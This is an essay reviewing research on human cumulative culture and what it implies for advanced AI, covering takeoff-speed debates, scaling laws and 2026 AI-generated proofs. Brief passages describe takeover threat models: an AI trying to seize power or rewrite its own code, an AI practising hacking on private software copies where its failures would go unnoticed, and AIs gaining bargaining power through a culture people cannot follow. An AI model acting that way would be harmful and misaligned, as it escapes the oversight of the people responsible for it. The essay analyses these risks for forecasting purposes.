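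Experiments have also had mixed results. The 2024 review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* cites studies in which larger or partially connected groups were more likely to accumulate improvements. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay and colleagues had people make paper planes, and flight distances improved over the generations only when each person had one earlier plane-maker to learn from, not two or four. They suspected that the extra planes overloaded people's memory. Henrich and Muthukrishna now think more contact helps only up to a point, because a closely connected population may settle on an inferior design before anyone has developed a better one. Electric cars are a possible example. They were more than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900, but largely disappeared for a century after Ford's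 Model T.

### Stranded explorers and forgotten kayaks

The evidence that people depend on inherited knowledge is much stronger than the evidence about population size. Boyd and colleagues describe the expedition of Sir John Franklin, whose ships became trapped in the ice off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. Every man died, although it was Britain's best-equipped polar expedition and carried food for three years. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make fur clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and survived with his crew.

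Henrich tells a similar story in his book about Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They copied the local Yandruwandrha people by eating nardoo, a fern, but did not copy the preparation that removes its toxin. Both died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandrha took him in.

These cases rule out the idea that an intelligent adult can work out how to live anywhere, but they are not controlled comparisons. Franklin had far more men to feed than a Netsilik hunting camp did, and scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning weakened his men. More importantly, the explorers and the local people had the same kind of brain, so comparing them can show only what knowledge adds. To find out what intelligence adds, we would have to vary intelligence and keep the teaching the same, as with the child and the chimpanzee raised in one house.

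A case from northwest Greenland avoids some of these problems because it follows one people over time. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but could not make them. They were intelligent and badly needed these tools, as their population was falling even though fish were plentiful. But they did not reinvent them, and went without for about 40 years until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and reintroduced all three.

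### Toddlers, apes and other animals

Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as tracking hidden objects, judging quantities and using tools, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social tasks, which included learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that.

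Henrich takes this as evidence that humans differ from apes mainly in social learning, but the children were only about two years old, which limits the conclusion. Human reasoning develops for many years after that, and adults would easily beat chimpanzees on the physical tasks. Testing adults would not isolate inborn ability either, because they have had years of teaching. The apes also had to learn from humans rather than from their own species.

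Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, mentions tests in which chimpanzees often do better than people, such as recalling the order of digits flashed briefly on a screen. He doubts that these tests show chimpanzees and people have equal brainpower. The chimpanzee in the digit test had been trained, so a fair comparison would need people with as much practice.

Recent studies have made the boundary between human and animal culture less sharp. When experienced pigeons fly with inexperienced ones, their routes home improve over successive generations. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) reproduced this with simulated navigators that had no sophisticated communication or thought. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges and colleagues (2024) trained a few bees to open a two-step puzzle box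 that untrained bees had failed to open, and some other bees learned how to open it by watching them. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in chimpanzees.

These findings weaken the claim that only humans can learn from others what they could not discover alone. But the researchers designed the two-step solution and taught it to the first bees, so the bees did not develop it themselves. Pigeons can shorten a route only until it is straight. No other species has shown anything like the open-ended growth of human technology.

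### How much the reasoning matters

*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex et al., 2019) reports an experiment on whether a technology can improve without its makers understanding it better. Participants, in 14 chains of five people, tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two settings and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In another set of chains, people also passed on written theories, and this did not help. Many theories covered only one of the two physical effects involved and drew attention away from the other.

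The result shows that people can improve a technology without understanding it, but not that most technology arose this way. The wheel had only four adjustable parts, participants saw an accurate result within seconds, and mistakes did no harm. Under those conditions people can succeed by trying things and keeping what works. With cassava, feedback takes years, and most changes to a working jet engine would ruin it. The participants also reasoned to some extent, since they chose each setting after seeing how earlier ones had done. A test of predictions may miss a rough sense of what to try next.

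The rival "cognitive niche" theory of Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby gives causal reasoning a much larger role, with culture spreading the effort of each discovery over everyone who learns it. Boyd and colleagues answer with the start-up model, in which making information easier to get does not by itself leave a population better off. But this result holds only if people copy indiscriminately. A population does benefit when its members judge when to copy and whether what they copied works, and that judgment is partly reasoning.

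The two theories make different predictions about what users know. If inventions spread as Pinker describes, people should usually learn the explanation along with the practice. Boyd and colleagues report that Fijian women avoid certain toxic sea creatures while pregnant or nursing. The women agree on which foods are forbidden but give quite different reasons. This favours Henrich's theory, as does the cassava example. Engineering and medicine fit Pinker's better, since students learn theories as well as procedures and use the theories to design new things. Much of the growth in human power in the last few centuries came from such fields, though their theories are also part of cumulative culture.

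Clarke and Heyes (2017), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, agree that culture is important but find gaps in Henrich's account of it. Henrich holds that people do not recognise well-designed practices as good for survival and reproduction, and they ask why such practices should then spread. Copying successful people is part of an answer, but it can also spread habits that are merely pleasant. They also point out that culture can weaken selection for a genetic trait as well as strengthen it. Cheese and yoghurt contain little lactose, so they reduced the pressure on dairy farmers to evolve the ability to digest milk.

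Their other main criticism concerns the origin of social learning. Henrich thinks natural selection gave humans inborn abilities for it, such as imitation. Clarke and Heyes suspect that children learn these abilities from the people around them, much as they learn to read. They cite a study of more than 100 infants that tested 11 gestures and found no imitation in the first nine weeks of life. They also cite a twin study that attributed only 30% of the differences in two-year-olds' imitation to genes. The twin study is weak support because it concerns differences between children. Genes could be entirely responsible for an ability that all children share and still explain none of the variation in it.

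If Clarke and Heyes are right, the inborn difference between humans and chimpanzees is smaller and more general than Henrich supposes. The differences they list are a tolerant temperament, a tendency to pay attention to other people, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn, remember and control one's own thinking. Those general abilities are close to what most people mean by intelligence, so their cultural account gives individual intelligence a larger role in making culture possible than Henrich's does.

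## What the cultural account implies for advanced AI

Some people who accept Henrich's account of human success conclude that AI will gain power slowly, because useful knowledge comes from long trial and error by many people. Others who accept it conclude that AI will be even more powerful than a comparison of brains suggests, because machines could share knowledge far better than people do. The two groups disagree about which limits on human culture come from the world, and so apply to any learner, and which come from human bodies and brains.

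### Trial and error

The forum essay *Limits to Learning* argues that AI progress will be slow. Its author thinks humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence, and that humans come to outperform chimpanzees because they constantly imitate others. The author also thinks even a cat's brain could be as good a language model as OpenAI's GPT-4 if someone could directly set the strength of its connections.

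The author supports this with scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model improves as its size and training data increase. Increasing size alone brings smaller and smaller gains, so a larger model soon needs more data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human skill at Go within days, but it could produce unlimited data by playing against itself. Nobody can simulate the rest of the world that well. An AI that tried to seize power or rewrite its own code would be doing something new, so it would probably fail at first, and people would probably notice.

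But scaling laws do not show that data limit every kind of mind equally. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths (2020) calculated in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that a person would have to talk nonstop for about 5,000 years to produce that many. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of this. Griffiths suggests that evolution may have given children a head start that works like earlier training. If so, developers might be able to give an AI a similar one.

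The point about new tasks is stronger. Reading about wars and coups does not give anyone practice in them, and people never wrote down much of what they know how to do. How far the need for practice protects us depends on whether people would notice an AI's early failures. For example, an AI could practise hacking on private copies of common software, where nobody outside would see it fail.

Other critics call the comparison with chimpanzees misleading because the first humans started cumulative culture almost from nothing, whereas a new AI would enter a world that already has an enormous stock of knowledge. An AI slightly better than people at adding to that stock would be one more contributor to the human economy, like an exceptionally able scientist. This is a good reply to fears about an AI with a slight advantage, but a poor one to fears about an AI with a large advantage or a million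 copies of the slightly better one.

*Limits to Learning* is sceptical of superintelligence and denies that any single AI could threaten humanity's existence, but it too warns that a group of AIs could do so more slowly. AIs running part of the economy could build up a separate culture that people could not follow. People would gradually lose the ability to manage without these AIs, which would then have a strong bargaining position. The essay therefore recommends checks such as the separation of powers, and argues that the search for a perfect set of machine values is a dead end.

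### Sharing and copying

Griffiths, who works in psychology and computer science at Princeton, treats cumulative culture as a way around human limitations. A person has less than a million hours to learn, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to transfer its contents directly to anyone else. Language, teaching, writing, companies and scientific journals let people pool what they learn despite these limits. AI developers can instead copy what one machine has learned directly into another, or train a single system on the experience of many machines running in parallel. Griffiths concludes that AI systems may not need language or teaching among themselves unless something keeps them separate.

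Griffiths was explaining what is distinctive about human minds and did not forecast how powerful AI would become. If he is right, though, the slow growth of human culture is a poor guide to how fast machines could accumulate knowledge. But faster sharing would not supply missing observations, and he names particle physics and cosmology as fields where data are scarce for machines too.

Patel put a similar case to Henrich in their 2025 interview, arguing that future AIs could copy everything they know without teaching the young, communicate without words, and grow to any population size. He suggested that people would look to them like the isolated Tasmanians. He also imagined a version of SpaceX staffed by AIs, whose owner could make a thousand copies of the company and set them to work on different hardware problems. Human companies cannot copy a successful culture so easily, and often lose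 their own as staff leave.

Henrich agreed that AI "holds great potential for expanding the collective brain", but said he had no strong opinions about any of these scenarios. He had several cautions:

- A huge number of innovations began as copying mistakes, which exact copying would remove.
- Chance meetings matter. He cited research showing that Silicon Valley companies refer to one another's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops.
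- Wars, pandemics, bad weather and economic crises bring new information into human societies. A population of very similar AIs might have too few such shocks.
- A practice that works now may fail a decade later, when everything around it has changed.

Henrich's 2004 model shows why the caution about mistakes matters. Exact copying reduces the copying loss, α, to zero. But if every copy also behaves identically, the variation, β, is zero too, and skill never improves however many copies there are. If the copies try different things and lose nothing in copying, any population improves. Even then, going from a thousand copies to a million only about doubles the improvement per generation, because improvement grows with the logarithm of the number of copies. Speed might matter more than numbers, since a generation of AIs could last hours instead of decades.

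Research on machine learning gives some support to the worry about uniformity. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, argue that the main challenge for further progress is to move from absorbing existing data to producing new data. Systems that learn by trial and reward can generate their own data, but in small, unchanging worlds they settle into repeating the same actions and stop learning. A language model carelessly trained on its own output gradually loses the rarer cases in the original data.

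Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also credit the double-slit experiment with prompting quantum physics, and say that a system trained on everything people knew before the experiment could not have predicted its result. This claim is too strong as a general rule about reasoning. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed in 1924 that electrons behave like waves, before experiments confirmed it, though he had other experimental results to build on.

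Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose a society of AIs whose competition and cooperation keep creating new problems to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaStar came to rival champions at the video game StarCraft II by training against several pools of opponents. But the researchers acknowledged in 2024 that such systems still failed to keep building new innovations on earlier ones, which human culture does.

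Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, doubts that larger groups of AIs would keep getting more intelligent. He writes that groups can make their members more foolish as well as more intelligent, and that science already gets less for each unit of effort. He raises the possibility that the two effects of groups now cancel out, so that neither people nor AIs can get much further. However, diminishing returns have so far slowed science without stopping it. He also advises against drawing any analogies with human society, since AI may develop quite differently.

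Developers could deal with most of Henrich's cautions by adding random variation, keeping teams of AIs apart or changing their tasks. Henrich himself suggested running many variants at once. It is harder to see how developers could speed up learning about institutions. Henrich credits one branch of Christianity with breaking Europe's extended families into nuclear ones, and doubts that an AI would have thought of this. People learned what the change did by living with it for centuries, and faster thinking would not have sped up that process.

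### Gradual progress or a sudden jump

People will have more time to respond if AIs surpass the human collective brain gradually rather than suddenly. Those who expect a sudden jump often cite how quickly humans outstripped other apes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered them in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021.

Christiano argued that natural selection had hardly been selecting for culture. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on technology or science, and an individual who passes on knowledge barely benefits, even if the group benefits greatly. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture could therefore fail to evolve for millions of years, then have a dramatic effect once they appeared. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness, so they should find simple improvements earlier, while each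 still makes only a small difference.

Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, divided this argument into two premises. He gave roughly 50% credence to the premise that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% to the premise that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. If the premises are independent, the chance that both are true is about 15%.

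Ngo's doubts about the first premise concern why other animals have so little culture. He put 45% on Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour culture, and 15% on cultural skills being too complex for these animals to evolve. He put the remaining 40% on culture being of little use to animals until their other abilities are good enough, partly because knowledge does not last long when copying is unreliable. If so, the usefulness of culture rises abruptly at some point, and AI developers could meet a similar jump however steadily they worked.

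On the second premise, Ngo noted that AI researchers had dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Researchers also leave the details of a modern AI to an automatic training process. They may therefore overlook an important improvement or be unable to specify the ability they want.

In the comments, one reader asked why such low credences had moved Ngo only slightly towards expecting a sudden jump. Ngo answered that the discussion had become a reply to a reply about a single example, so not much depended on it. Another reader objected that Christiano's argument does not require developers to be especially clever, only to keep judging AIs by their usefulness. This objection is fair. Developers can miss some improvements and still make fairly steady progress, so Ngo's second premise requires more of them than Christiano's argument does.

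In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had once found the comparison with human evolution fairly convincing. He changed his mind after concluding that a sharp cultural shift, which AI training would lack, partly caused humanity's rise. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have its own advantages, since human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas developers could run more and more of an AI. Ngo objected that it was hard to make a trained network use more computing power. That was a reasonable objection in 2021, but current models can work much longer on hard problems, and developers run them in large teams.

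Yudkowsky also thought it a mistake to treat culture as a unique complication in human history. He said we should expect AI to have thresholds too, even if we cannot name them in advance. Ngo answered that people will do whatever AIs cannot yet do, so the world will change less abruptly when an AI gains a missing ability. Early humans, by contrast, had no species more advanced than themselves to learn from or work with. Yudkowsky accepted something like this for the period before AI becomes powerful enough to bypass the human economy. Their remaining disagreement was therefore partly about how long AIs will need people, which we cannot learn from human evolution.

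In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope gives a more specific reason not to expect a jump. Other animals lose most of what they learn when they die, and progress sped up once humans could pass on much of what they had learned. Pope concludes that if this explains the human jump, and AI training does not waste learning in the same way, human evolution gives no reason to expect a jump in AI.

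Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, argues that we don't know the first part of this. Animals already had ways to pass on what they learned, including imitation. He points to mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex. If the means of transmission already existed, something else must have made transmission so much more valuable. Kulveit suggests that culture itself may have begun to evolve, which led to the discovery of fire, language and specialised trade.

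The evidence from mirror neurons is weak, since monkeys have them but imitate poorly. Kulveit is convincing on the more general point that gene-culture coevolution has since reshaped human brains, so the abilities of modern children do not show which change came first. He imagines a world in which repeating exactly 128 bits gives an ancestor magical powers. In that world, the jump would depend on finding the right message, however much animals could already transmit. We don't know how closely real history resembled this, so human history gives little support for confidently predicting a jump in AI or ruling one out. Gradual progress might not leave much time anyway, since even Christiano expected AI to advance much faster than in mainstream forecasts.

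### A test from mathematics

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the number of links, a goal computer scientists had pursued for decades. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to check, simplify and clarify the result.

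This counts against the strong claim that a better mind gains little without new observations. The problem needed no laboratory, and human experts had access to the same earlier research for more than twenty years before Astra solved it. But Astra learned from human work, so the result does not show that it could have invented the subject by itself. The result also does not measure individual intelligence alone, because the model had read far more than any one expert and may have made many more attempts.

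Another result from the same week supports this reading. Anthropic published a proof of a conjecture from the late 1970s that one basic quantity in algebra is far harder to compute than another that looks much like it. OpenAI published its own proof later that day. *Limits to Learning* argues that if Einstein had died as a baby, someone else would soon have discovered relativity, because the necessary ideas were already available. The near-simultaneous proofs are consistent with that argument, though OpenAI may have hurried to publish after seeing Anthropic's. But people had worked on the conjecture for over forty years, so the available ideas were not enough without solvers able to use them.

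The recent proofs also do more than rearrange familiar arguments. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code". She also found the proof almost impossible to read without AI help.

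The spanning tree result only partly supports the claim that AI will be stronger than a comparison of brains suggests. It shows that a machine can inherit and extend human knowledge. But people chose the problem, checked the answer and published it, so the result is not evidence that a society of AIs would build up its own culture.

Mathematics also suits AI in ways that politics and industry do not. Nearly everything a mathematician needs to know is written down, a wrong proof harms nobody, and software can often check a correct one within hours. By contrast, building a factory involves waiting for materials and machines, and anyone seeking political power faces opponents who hide their plans and change them in response.

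Even a major mathematical discovery may bring almost no practical power. The best earlier method for finding spanning trees without random choices, from 2000, was slower than the new algorithm only by a factor that stays below about five for any network that could exist. In 2002, two computer scientists published a method that they proved was as fast as possible, apart from a constant factor, although they didn't know how fast that was. The new algorithm implies that their method already ran in linear time. Programming and hacking are more worrying. As in mathematics, a machine can test its attempts immediately, but success can give control over banks, power grids and other computers.
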